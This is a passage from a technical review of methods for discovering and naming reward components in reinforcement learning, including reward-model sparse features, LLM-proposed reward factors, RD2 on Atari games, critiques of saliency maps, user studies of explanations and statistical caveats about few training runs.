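Researchers usually name a feature by giving a language model the texts that activate it and asking what they have in common. GPT-4o described one of SARM's features as being about communication, privacy and ethical considerations. The feature's example texts include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, but also a stock offer to answer further questions, so it may partly detect polite closing lines. *SparseRM* (2025) uses sparse features to judge whether statements are true and takes the features' names from a public database. The most prominent features include "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also ones for jokes and concluding statements, which are much less closely related to truth.

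Another approach starts with the names. A researcher collects pairs of texts that differ in a named quality, such as confidence, averages the difference between their embeddings, and checks whether this direction lines up with the reward. Nadaf found that moving the Skywork model's activity in the "confidence" direction raised the score by 0.77 per unit. The "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71 per unit, although hedging sounds like the opposite. The two sets of texts probably share some quality that the model rewards but the names do not capture.

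These directions also depend on which language model writes the texts. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts for six concepts and compared the resulting directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.67, but for repetition it was −0.25, although both sets of texts looked correct. In a separate list of 11 concepts, "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so the two names described nearly the same direction. The shared preference direction had cosines of only about 0.03 to 0.08 with the named concepts. These values were often higher than expected by chance, but the concepts still don't account for most of that direction.

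A component named for another quality may actually measure answer length. Eldagla and colleagues tested this and found that choosing the answer with more words agreed with people only 50.8% of the time, so length cannot explain their shared direction. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), however, high-reward solutions were typically longer than low-reward ones, so a feature that appears to detect good reasoning might instead detect length or whether the solution was finished. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning is another useful check, because *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces unstable preferences to features that change under such rewording.

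A name based only on the texts that activate a feature leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an AI agent that examines both the activating texts and how the output changes when the feature is altered. The agent revises its description when either kind of evidence contradicts it. After the agent learned from its own successful revisions, the share of descriptions that passed both checks rose from 58% to 92%. These tests used a general language model, but the same procedure could be applied to a reward model's features.

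### Components written as code

A language model can also propose components before any data are analysed. *Latent Reward* does this for simulated tasks in which the agent receives only one return R at the end of an episode. Its method, LaRe, works as follows:

1. Give GPT-4o a description of the task, its goal and the meaning of each number in the state.
2. Ask for several Python functions that compute factors relevant to performance, then ask for one improved version.
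3. Run the code on random states and return any error messages to GPT-4o until it works.
4. Train a network f to turn the factors φ(s, a) into a reward for each step, by minimising (R − Σ_t f(φ(s_t, a_t)))².
5. Train the agent on these estimated rewards.

Without code checking, only 0% to 40% of the functions ran, depending on the task. GPT-4o typically wrote about five factors, even for a humanoid robot whose state has 376 numbers. In that task, the factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true reward at each step, compared with 0.20 for the original state variables. In a game where several agents chase others, the factors' average correlation was only 0.12.

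The sum in step 4 runs over time steps rather than factors, and f can combine the factors in any way, so LaRe does not normally produce one reward component per factor. A simplified version does this by multiplying each factor by +1 or −1 and adding the results, with the signs chosen to best fit the returns. Five factors allow only 32 combinations of signs, so almost everything about the components comes from GPT-4o. An agent trained with this version still learned better than one that received only the final return, which suggests that the factors themselves were useful.

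For the humanoid robot's task of standing up, GPT-4o proposed height and safe control, which both match terms in the true reward. It also proposed stability, which is a sensible goal but not part of the true reward. The proposed components could still fit the returns well despite this mistake, because a more stable robot may also stand higher.

The more a language model already knows about a reward, the less its output counts as discovery. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a model the program that computes the reward and asks it to separate and name the terms, which is translation rather than discovery. *Latent Reward* withholds the program but provides the goal and labels every state variable. The standard robot tasks and their reward functions are also public, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. *Latent Reward* also includes a newly designed task, where recall is less of a concern.

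LaRe can learn from the returns which proposed factors are useful, but it cannot add a factor that GPT-4o left out. Suppose Monster-Treasure also had an unmentioned penalty for standing on one square. If none of the factors recorded the agent's position, f could not represent the penalty, however many episodes the agent played.

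## Do the components match anything a person would name?

GPT-4o's factors come with names such as height and stability. RD2 and the other methods that learn from the reward return numbered components, which a person then has to interpret. The name "treasure" fits a component if it gives the right reward for treasures and zero for everything else. The best way to check this is to build a game whose reward is the sum of known terms, train the method on only that sum, and compare its components with the original terms.

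### When the true terms are known

Lin and colleagues did this with Monster-Treasure. They give RD2's predictions for four examples:

| What happens | True components | Predicted treasure | Predicted monster | True total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Treasure only | 2, 0 | 1.85 | 0.13 | 2 | 1.99 |
| Monster only | 0, −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 | −2 | −2.00 |
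| Both | 2, −2 | 1.92 | −1.84 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last row is the most impressive because the total reward is 0, just as when nothing happens, yet RD2 predicts almost the full +2 and −2. The masks make this possible, since a treasure component that cannot use the monster's position has to output the same value whether or not the monster is there.

The components have an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for the total. In every row one component is too high and the other too low, so the errors nearly cancel. If the two errors were unrelated, the total would typically be off by about 0.19. We would expect the errors to cancel like this if value can move between the components, as the function f of the agent's position can.

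RD2's losses do not limit f, but networks usually start with outputs near zero, and training does not push them to add a large f to one component and subtract it from the other. This is probably why the errors are around 0.1 rather than 5. R-Mask, the later method with similar losses, shifted about twice as much value between the components on its version of the game.

So RD2 can recover terms that a person would name, at least when it receives six separate coordinates and each reward source has its own object. In Atari games, the input is a screen image rather than a list of coordinates.

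### Rewards of known size

In some Atari games, the size of a reward shows which event caused it. In *UpNDown*, with rewards scaled as in the RD2 experiments, jumping on another car is worth 2 and hitting a flag is worth 3. In *Gopher*, filling a hole is worth 0.15 and catching a gopher 0.8. Lin and colleagues show RD2's output for two frames of each event:

| Event | Reward | Component 1 | Component 2 |
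|---|---|---|---|
| *UpNDown*: car | 2 | 1.68 and 1.98 | 0.34 and 0.03 |
| *UpNDown*: flag | 3 | 0.13 and 0.35 | 2.85 and 2.78 |
| *Gopher*: hole | 0.15 | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| *Gopher*: gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

The *UpNDown* components come close to "cars" and "flags", though between 1% and 17% of each reward goes to the other component. RD2's reward networks take the screen and the action as input, but not the reward, so they must have learned to distinguish the two events from the screen.

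In *Gopher*, 26% to 29% of the reward for catching a gopher goes to component 1, which Lin and colleagues associate with holes. That component gives about twice as much reward for a gopher as for a hole. A different pair of names fits the numbers better. If component 1 gave 0.15 for any scoring event and component 2 gave an extra 0.65 for a gopher, the largest error in the four *Gopher* frames would be 0.09, compared with 0.24 for "holes" and "gophers". Eight frames from two games are too few to establish which names are right, but they show that a name can easily seem plausible and still match the rewards poorly.

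Lin and colleagues are also inconsistent about *UpNDown*. They match component 1 with cars, as in the table, but with flags when they discuss pictures of what each component responds to. The numbering is arbitrary, so the pictures may come from another training run in which the components were numbered differently, or one of the passages may contain a mistake.

Where reward size can be used to check the components, a hand-written rule that sorts rewards by size would also separate the events, without any leakage. Automatic discovery would be more useful in a game where two events give the same reward or happen together, but these eight frames include neither case.

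### Letting each component play *Seaquest*

Lin and colleagues studied the 2019 distributional method on *Seaquest* with two components. In one recorded run, component 1 supplies most of the reward when the submarine is near the surface, where it rescues divers and refills its oxygen. Component 2 supplies most of it when the submarine shoots sharks. They also counted which actions have the highest value under each component over a run. For component 1, this tends to be going up, and for component 2, it is going down while firing.

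They then let each component choose the actions alone, which never happens during training. Component 1 kept the submarine close to the surface. Component 2 hunted sharks aggressively and soon died from lack of oxygen. This behaviour is better evidence than a plot of estimated rewards, because those estimates also contain spikes caused by prediction errors. But the behaviour is still partly a product of the training objective, which pushes the components towards different best actions.

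The names "divers" and "sharks" fit only loosely. Refilling oxygen scores no points by itself, but it keeps the submarine alive to score later, including from sharks. An accurate forecast of the points from sharks would therefore fall as the oxygen ran out. An agent that maximised this forecast should normally surface in time, but Component 2's agent did not.

The simplest explanation for this is that component 1 contains much of the value of staying alive and component 2 much of the value of attacking. Lin and colleagues themselves describe component 1 as mainly the return from surviving and rescuing divers. Two other factors could also explain it. When component 2 alone controls play, the agent reaches situations that the full agent avoids, where the network has had little training, and discounting makes distant sharks count for little. "Survive" and "attack" are names a person might use,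 but they describe ways of playing rather than sources of points.

### Decisive splits and screen regions

Grimm and Singh measure how decisively their method assigns each reward to one of its n components. Their saturation score is

P = (largest share − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),

which is 0 if all components get equal shares and 1 if one component gets the whole reward. They averaged it over the positive rewards that a randomly acting player collected:

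| Components | Pacman | Seaquest | Assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.989 | 0.990 |

Even the lowest score, 0.940 with five components, means the largest share averages about 95%. Equal halves would score 0, so these results rule them out.

However, the score doesn't measure whether the components mean anything to a person. The split that gives one component all the reward and the other zero scores 1. So does a rule that sends a reward to component 1 if the number of bright pixels is even and to component 2 if it is odd. A correct split can also score badly. If an agent collects a treasure worth 2 and a coin worth 1 in the same step, the correct shares are two thirds and one third, and the score is (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/3.

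To see what the components had learned, Grimm and Singh divided the screen into 10 × 10 pixel squares and let a random player act for 100,000 steps. Whenever it scored, they recorded how the reward was split and where the player was. For *Assault*, they used the horizontal position of the player's laser. Each component generally gave reward in its own region of the screen, though the regions became less distinct as the number of components increased.

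A person could loosely call a component "the left half of the maze", but probably wouldn't explain Pacman's score that way. To a person, eating pellets in different corners is the same kind of event, but those pellets can belong to different components.

The plots would make it hard to find anything else because they sort rewards by position alone. A component for one kind of event would show up only if that event happened in a distinct part of the screen. In *Seaquest*, rescues happen at the surface, so a component for the top of the screen could also be a component for divers. But a random player probably rescues few divers, and its rewards would come mostly from shooting. Sorting the same records by event as well as position would have been more informative.

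Grimm and Singh trained four decompositions and used only the best-scoring one for their later learning curves. The curves average four random seeds, all with that same decomposition, so they don't show whether another training run would have found the same regions.

### Saliency maps

Both papers by Lin and colleagues also use saliency maps, which are pictures of the pixels that most affect a network's output. For RD2, the value at each pixel is

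|∂r_i/∂(pixel)|,

the size of the change in component i for a tiny change in that pixel. In *Gopher*, the map for component 1 highlights the ground when the agent fills a hole, and the map for component 2 stays on the gopher. For *Seaquest*, the 2019 paper uses the Q-value of the chosen action instead of the reward. Component 1's map highlights the oxygen display, and component 2's highlights sharks and places where sharks are likely to appear.

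Reading names directly off such pictures is risky, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

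Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the network's weights as they had before. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. A viewer might conclude from the outline that the network had recognised the bird.

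Plain gradients, which both decomposition papers use, passed these tests. This removes one objection to the Atari maps, but a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the randomisation test on newer methods and also warns that a map can be sensitive to a network's weights without being faithful.

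Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a component that rewards sharks looks the same as one that penalizes them. If component 1 is "divers plus twice the sharks" and component 2 is "minus the sharks", both maps will highlight sharks, and neither will show that the components partly cancel. A map also gives little information about how much of a reward each component contains. The *Gopher* maps look cleanly separated although more than a quarter of the gopher reward is in the wrong component.

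Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out another ambiguity, which affects the *Seaquest* maps. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. If the oxygen display is bright on the map, more oxygen may raise component 1's forecast for every action equally, without changing which action has the highest forecast. One can separate the two by also measuring the *advantage*, the value of an action relative to the value of the state.

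Huber and colleagues tested five methods that map which parts of the screen matter to an agent by covering or blurring them, using 1,000 states from each of four games. In one test, they hid the whole screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the agent's output should recover quickly. The methods performed quite differently depending on whether the output was the Q-value or the advantage, so a map that is accurate for one may not be accurate for the other.

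### Changing the game instead of the pixels

The most direct evidence against relying on saliency maps comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used the maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of those came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues question whether any observation could prove such a claim false.

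They then tested three explanations by editing the state of the game, so that every altered screen was one the game could actually draw:

- **Breakout.** An agent's map lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, as if it were aiming for the gap. When the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the bright area did not follow the gap as expected.
- **Amidar, displayed score.** The score was often as bright as the player's own character. The researchers froze it, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, to varying degrees, while the brightness of the score stayed almost the same.
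- **Amidar, enemies.** Nearby enemies seemed brighter than distant ones. Measurements found no substantial relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their criticism applies more strongly to the *Seaquest* maps than to RD2's, because a Q-value depends on a long chain of future events, like the behaviour they studied, while RD2's components predict the reward for a single step. Even so, a *Gopher* map that highlights a hole does not show what happens to component 1 when the hole disappears.

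*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make the maps more systematic by tracking them throughout training instead of relying on a few selected frames. Tests of faithfulness also have weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the results depend on how large the altered patches are and what replaces them. Putting a black square over a shark might remove the shark, or it might create an object the network has never seen.

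### What people learn from named components

Discovered components could help people understand an agent if they had clear meanings, and there is good evidence that named components help. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 people with no training in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with bars showing the Q-value of each reward component, and a fourth saw the game with both the maps and the bars.

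Afterwards, participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Scores also differed significantly between everyone who had seen the bars and everyone who had not (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a fault in the agent. When it was about to attack an enemy, it predicted large penalties for harming its own side, because during training it had sometimes taken random actions and hit friendly units. The participants could spot the fault because the designers had labelled the bar "friendly damage", which made a penalty for attacking an enemy look odd. With an unnamed component, the same pattern could mean that the agent was mistaken or that the viewer had guessed the wrong name.

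More explanation did not always help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the decisions, the group given both explanations did worst and the group given none did best. Some participants said the amount of information confused them.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two larger studies in which participants said which of two components an agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. In one, 127 people judged cars on a motorway, with components for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right. In the other, 159 people judged *Pacman* agents, with components for normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying.

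Bars improved people's answers in both studies. One car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a fairly small difference. People who saw bars for randomly sampled moments ranked the two correctly 44% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw videos. When the moments were chosen for their importance, the figures were 55% with bars and 26% with videos. Participants did not report a matching increase in confidence or satisfaction, so asking them whether an explanation helped would have missed much of the benefit.

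Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well, because the questions were about the components the bars displayed. They also updated each component separately, as the Hybrid Reward Architecture does, so the bars do not reliably predict what the agent will collect. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by training all components on the same policy.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports two more studies, which combine component bars with pictures of what would have happened after a different action. In the studies by Anderson and by Septon, people wrote the components before training. No published study appears to have tested whether seeing components discovered by an algorithm helps people understand an agent better. The benefits found so far may come largely from the components' names, which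 discovered components lack.

### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing experiment would use a game with several reward terms that the researchers know but withhold from the method. The method should work from images, and the game should include two events with equal rewards and allow events to coincide. Researchers could build the game with Toybox, the editable versions of Atari games that Atrey and colleagues used. After training, they would match each component to the true term it most resembles and report the error for each one, as Lin and colleagues did for Monster-Treasure.

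They should also change one object at a time. Start with an agent that meets the treasure and the monster together, and remove either object. Each cell gives the change in the first component and then in the second:

| Split | Treasure removed | Monster removed |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure and monster | −2, 0 | 0, +2 |
| r/2 and r/2 | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| r and 0 | −2, 0 | +2, 0 |
| Half the treasure, and everything else | −1, −1 | 0, +2 |
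| Treasure + f and monster − f | −2, 0 | 0, +2 |

Both changes are necessary because removing only the treasure would not distinguish the true split from the split into r and 0. The split in the last row passes both tests because f cancels when the agent stays put, so researchers should also check that the components are zero in states where nothing happens.

This kind of test works without the true terms. In *Gopher*, researchers could take a frame in which the agent catches a gopher and move the gopher away. Component 1's output should stay the same if it stands for holes, but fall to about zero if it stands for any scoring event. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes a similar test in earlier work, which used saliency maps to look for flaws in a learned reward function and then checked them with hand-made inputs.

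Another part of the experiment would withhold certain combinations from training. The method could train on treasures and collisions that happen separately, then be tested on both at once. The true components would still add up to the correct total, but a single network that has learned the whole reward would not necessarily predict 0 for a combination it has never seen. The error in the total would therefore provide evidence about the components on these new combinations, although it provides almost none on familiar states.

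Researchers would also need to train the method from many random seeds and compare the results after matching up their components. In Grimm and Singh's room with a reward in each corner, for example, dividing the room into left and right is just as good as dividing it into top and bottom, so runs with two components should disagree. If runs disagree, the criterion has not determined the components, even if each run looks sensible. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has, because every run could share the same bias, such as one towards screen regions.

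Finally, the names need a test. One group of people could look at examples of a component's output and write a name for it. A second group would see only the name and predict the component's output in new states, including edited ones. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) similarly evaluates explanations of game-playing agents by having a language model read the explanation and predict the agent's decision in an unseen state. For comparison, the second group should also receive names for the designer's terms and for the components of an arbitrary split, such as the one based on counting bright pixels. A discovered component's name would be justified if people predicted its output about as well as that of the designer's terms and much better than that of the arbitrary components.

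## Do discovered components speed up learning, and why?

A component that nobody can name may still help an agent learn faster. For example, an agent might benefit from keeping a separate prediction for each half of Pacman's maze. All three discovery methods that researchers have tried on Atari led to faster learning than a standard agent on at least some games, but it is much less clear that the components caused the improvement.

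### Learned policies as actions

Grimm and Singh trained a policy for each component and then had a new deep Q-network (DQN) choose among these policies instead of the game's own actions. At each step, the DQN picks a policy and takes the action it recommends. The baseline was an ordinary DQN that chose among the original actions.

On *Seaquest* and *Assault*, the score of the agent with learned policies rose faster but levelled off lower. The lower plateau is unsurprising because an agent with two policies can choose between at most two actions in any state. If both policies select up, it cannot go down. Scores on these games generally improved with the number of components, perhaps simply because more policies give the agent more actions to choose from. On *Pacman*, three policies did slightly better than the DQN, but adding more did not reliably help.

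In a second test, Grimm and Singh changed the games so that the player scored only inside one region of the screen. The agent with the old policies again learned faster on *Seaquest* and *Assault*, and this time its final score was competitive with the DQN's.

These comparisons favour the learned policies, which had already been trained to score, while the DQN started from scratch. Grimm and Singh suggest this as the reason for the faster rise. Finding the components also took a great deal of play, so the first test does not show that they reduce the total experience needed. Reusing old policies makes more sense when the reward changes, but then the fair comparison is with a DQN that has also been trained on the original game. Another useful baseline would be several policies trained on the whole reward from different random seeds. If they gave the same head start, splitting the reward would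 not explain it.

### Adding components to Rainbow

In 2019, Lin and colleagues avoided the head start by adding their distributional components to Rainbow and training both agents from scratch on six games. Each run lasted 25 million training steps (100 epochs of 250,000), and each learning curve averages three runs. They report that their agent did significantly better than Rainbow with either two or three components.

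Three components beat two on *Seaquest* and *UpNDown*, but two did about as well or better on *Gopher* and *Asterix*. Lin and colleagues suggest that games with more complicated rules benefit from more components. But they describe *Seaquest* as having two sources of reward, sharks and divers, so the best number of components need not match the number of sources.

### One Q-network per component

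RD2 goes further and gives each component its own training target. Lin and colleagues train a Q-network for each component by minimising

[Q_i(s, a) − r_i − γ·Q_i(s′, a′)]²,

where r_i is the estimated component reward and a′ is the action with the highest *total* Q-value in the next state. Suppose that the next state is the one where the agent in Monster-Treasure chooses between left, with Q-values of 1.2 for treasure and −0.3 for the monster, and right, with 1.6 and −1.1. If the current reward is zero and γ = 0.9, the targets are:

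| Choice of a′ | Treasure target | Monster target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total (left for both) | 1.08 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Best for each component (right, left) | 1.44 | −0.27 | 1.17 |

Ordinary Q-learning would use 0.9 times the best total, which is also 0.81. The value in the second row is higher than the agent can get, because the agent would have to go both ways at once.

The sum matches the original objective only if the estimated components add up to the reward, and an error that differs between actions could change which action is best. RD2 therefore also trains the total on the real reward, and it gives the component targets a low learning rate.

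The test games included *Gopher*, *UpNDown*, *Asterix* and *Centipede*, again with three runs each. RD2 started below both Rainbow and the 2019 method but later overtook them. Lin and colleagues attribute the weak start to noise in the early component rewards. RD2 trains at roughly 80% of Rainbow's speed, so the same number of steps takes about 25% longer, and its advantage over Rainbow is smaller when measured by computing time than by steps.

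### With a table, the split makes no difference

Choosing a′ by the total has a consequence that narrows down the possible causes of the gain. Fatemi and Tavakoli add up the updates of all the components. In the simplest case, with learning rate α, each Q_i(s, a) changes by

α·[r_i + γ·Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)].

Since a′ has the highest total, the sum over components is

α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

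which is the ordinary Q-learning update. Suppose that each component has its own table covering every state and action. If the tables start with the same total as a single table, the totals stay identical after every step, and so does the agent's behaviour. This is true of treasure and monster, of two equal halves and of any other split that adds up.

Splitting the reward cannot speed up learning by itself. Any speedup has to come from generalisation, where experience in one state improves the predictions for others. One way to improve generalisation is to give each component fewer inputs, as van Seijen and colleagues did in the fruit task. A neural network can also generalise better if training it on the additional predictions produces more useful features.

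Lin and colleagues favour the first of these reasons for RD2. Each component reward depends on only part of the state, so they expect its Q-value to do the same. But a Q-value can depend on more inputs than its reward does, as when the agent detours around the monster. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many inputs the Q-values used.

### Extra predictions, varied features and network size

Zhang and colleagues describe component values as auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions a network learns to make because doing so improves its features. In Monster-Treasure, a network that predicts only the current reward can treat meeting both objects like meeting neither, because +2 and −2 cancel. A network that also predicts the +2 and −2 separately must distinguish the two cases, and what it learns about the objects may help elsewhere.

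This could explain RD2's gain but not the 2019 method's, because the 2019 method's components have no targets of their own. Its one-hot codes let each component amplify different features, and a network with more varied features may learn faster whatever the components represent. The gain might also come from using a larger network, even if the split into components isn't useful.

In 2019, Lin and colleagues kept the network about as large as Rainbow's by giving each component a smaller histogram. One reviewer suspected that small histograms might be easier to learn, and asked for a version with 51 values per component. Lin and colleagues replied that it performed similarly or slightly better, and credited any improvement to the larger network. In the appendix of the published paper, however, they report that it performed worse.

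The two accounts have opposite implications for the reviewer's suspicion. Similar results would count against it, while worse results would support it, because part of the gain would then depend on small histograms. Yet the appendix cites the worse results as evidence that small histograms are not the cause.

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the 2019 method one at a time and found that each contributed. Removing the term that gives components different best actions changed performance significantly, and they conclude that learning a decomposition greatly improves performance. But the term also pushes apart the predicted total returns of different actions, which could make good actions easier to distinguish even if the components were meaningless. Applying a similar term to random pairs of actions in ordinary Rainbow would test this.

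### What happens when RD2 learns equal halves

The corresponding tests of RD2 are more informative. Lin and colleagues reported them in reply to reviewers:

| Loss removed | Effect on the components | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | They no longer have to add up to the reward | Much worse |
| Exclusivity | They become two equal halves | No useful speed-up |
| Size | Not reported | Mainly worse later in training |

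The middle row is good evidence that network size is not the whole explanation. The agent still had a network for each component, but the networks did not help when both learned the same thing, so something about having different components seems to matter. Equal halves also provide no additional training signal, since each is the total divided by two.

These results do not show that the components have to be the real ones. In the first row, which drops the reconstruction loss, the Q-networks learn from component rewards that may be unrelated to the game, so the agent's poor performance is unsurprising. Lin and colleagues describe this as learning from a random decomposition, but a random decomposition would still add up to the reward. Neither row tests an arbitrary split into two different components with the correct sum, such as rewards earned on the left and right of the screen.

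### StarGunner

*StarGunner*, one of the six games in the 2019 study, comes close to such a test. When a reviewer asked how the method would do with a single source of reward, Lin and colleagues answered that *StarGunner* already had only one. Their agent beat Rainbow there too. To their surprise, one component focused on the upper part of the screen and the other on the lower part.

If a game has only one source of reward, separating reward sources cannot explain a gain. The gain could still come from dividing the state usefully, if predicting rewards near the top of the screen mostly requires information from the top. The components would then help even though a designer would not list them as reward terms. Having two sets of features, or the term that pushes actions apart, might also have helped regardless of which part of the screen each component used.

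Lin and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. After reading their reply, the reviewer still wanted them to investigate why the method improves performance when its main assumption appears to be false. Lin and colleagues promised to test more games and look for what the failures have in common, but the published paper still covers six games and describes no failures.

### Learning with the true components

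If agents learn faster because of real components, an agent that receives them from the start should do especially well. Zhang and colleagues wrote such components for six games: *AirRaid*, *Asteroids*, *Gopher*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *UpNDown* and *Pong*. In *Gopher*, for example, one component contains the 80 points for a monster and another the 20 points for removing a hole. In *UpNDown*, they separated the points for enemy cars, flags and staying alive.

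Even so, on several games, Zhang and colleagues' agent failed to beat MMDQN over three runs per game. MMDQN is a similar distributional agent that learns only from the total reward. They suspect that good play on Atari may not depend on the joint distribution of returns.

This result weakens the case for real components, since even perfect knowledge of the sources did not reliably help. It doesn't refute Lin and colleagues' results, because the agent had the harder job of learning how the sub-returns vary together. The missing comparison is between an agent that learns the mean of each true component, choosing a′ by the total, and the same agent learning only the total.

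The gains that van Seijen and colleagues got from hand-designed components don't show that discovered components speed up learning, because their architecture can also use knowledge that a discovery method doesn't have. They explain that it can, for instance, remove features that are irrelevant to a component or mark states after which no more of that component's reward is available.

### Splits that help without meaning anything

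Fatemi and Tavakoli show that a split can be useful for purely numerical reasons. They consider a game with rewards from 0 to 100, where small rewards are easily lost among large ones. One of their schemes divides a reward of 50 into

50 = 1 × 1 + 9 × 1 + 90 × 0.44.

The three component rewards are 1, 1 and about 0.44. No component ever exceeds 1, so all are on a similar scale, but none corresponds to a particular event. A drawback is that the third component has a weight of 90, so an error of 0.01 in it becomes an error of 0.9 in the total.

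Even identical copies of the reward can be useful. Their weights have to add up to 1, but each copy can learn its values on a different numerical scale. Adding the copies combines the strengths of these scales, which can work better than using any single one.

Fatemi and Tavakoli tested splitting the reward by sign on 55 Atari games. Their agent, LogLinDQN, predicts positive and negative rewards separately on a scale that is logarithmic near zero and linear for larger values. With their settings, a small difference near zero counts about 50 times as much as the same difference near 1. A logarithm cannot take negative numbers, so the agent needs two components. LogLinDQN clearly improved on most baselines and came close to Rainbow's average score with a much simpler design.

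They did not test the sign split on its own, so its contribution is unknown. By the argument above, it would contribute nothing with a table and an ordinary linear scale. The experiment gives a reason not to treat a higher score as evidence of meaningful components, because a split can also improve the score by changing the numbers a network has to predict.

Components can affect learning more when an algorithm uses them to decide which parts of a run to correct. Terzolo and colleagues divide a language-model agent's reward among a list of subtasks. For each subtask, their method measures how much better or worse a run did than others in its group and concentrates the correction around the step where that subtask affected the outcome. The components change which words the model learns from, whereas in RD2's table version they cancel out of the total. Since people fix the list in advance,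 this work does not show whether discovered subtasks would do as well.

### Which games?

Six games are a small part of the Atari collection, and the results could differ on the rest. The senior reviewer of the 2019 paper encouraged Lin and colleagues to test more, and asked how they had chosen the six and whether the selection was unconsciously biased. Lin and colleagues had described their games as having several reward sources, but they also said that *StarGunner* has only one.

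The same question came up a year later in the published reviews of *RD2* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. One reviewer called the choice of games non-standard, was sceptical of the large margin over Rainbow, and warned that settings tuned on a few Atari games often do not carry over to others. Lin and colleagues replied that they had followed their earlier study in choosing games with several sources of reward, and promised more games in the appendix. The reviewer accepted this and raised the score.

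Choosing which games to report after seeing the results could make a lead due to luck look convincing. If components made no difference, an agent that used them would lead on all six games by luck only once in 64 attempts. But if researchers tried 12 games and kept the best six, the agent would lead on all six 61% of the time. There is no evidence that Lin and colleagues did this. Results on all the games, or on a list fixed beforehand, would remove the doubt.

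Tuning can favour a new method in a similar way. Lin and colleagues searched for good settings for RD2, and in 2019 they had to choose the weight of the term that separates the components. The Rainbow baseline in that study used the default settings of Dopamine, a public collection of Atari agents. Lin and colleagues say neither method is sensitive to its settings within a reasonable range.

### Are three runs enough?

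Two runs of the same agent can end with very different scores because of randomness in the network's initial weights, the game and the agent's exploration. To measure how much this matters, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five agents 100 times each on 26 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to see what a typical study would have found.

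In "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice", comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. With three runs, a standard method of computing 95% confidence intervals made them too narrow. The paper still recommends reporting intervals, along with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and varies less than the median. It also explains that small studies are common because five runs on each of more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

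Their agents trained for only 100,000 steps, so the exact numbers do not apply to runs of 25 million. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a closer comparison. They ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games for 50 million steps. These are averages over the games, with scores rescaled so that 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest possible or observed:

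| Agent | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11.1 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 5.3 |
| Rainbow | 48.8 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 4.3 |

If a researcher runs Rainbow three times, then three times again, the two averages typically differ by about 3.5 points (4.3 × √(2/3), where 4.3 is the standard deviation). A difference of 7 points, an eighth of Rainbow's average score, would not be unusual, so three runs are weak evidence of a 10% improvement.

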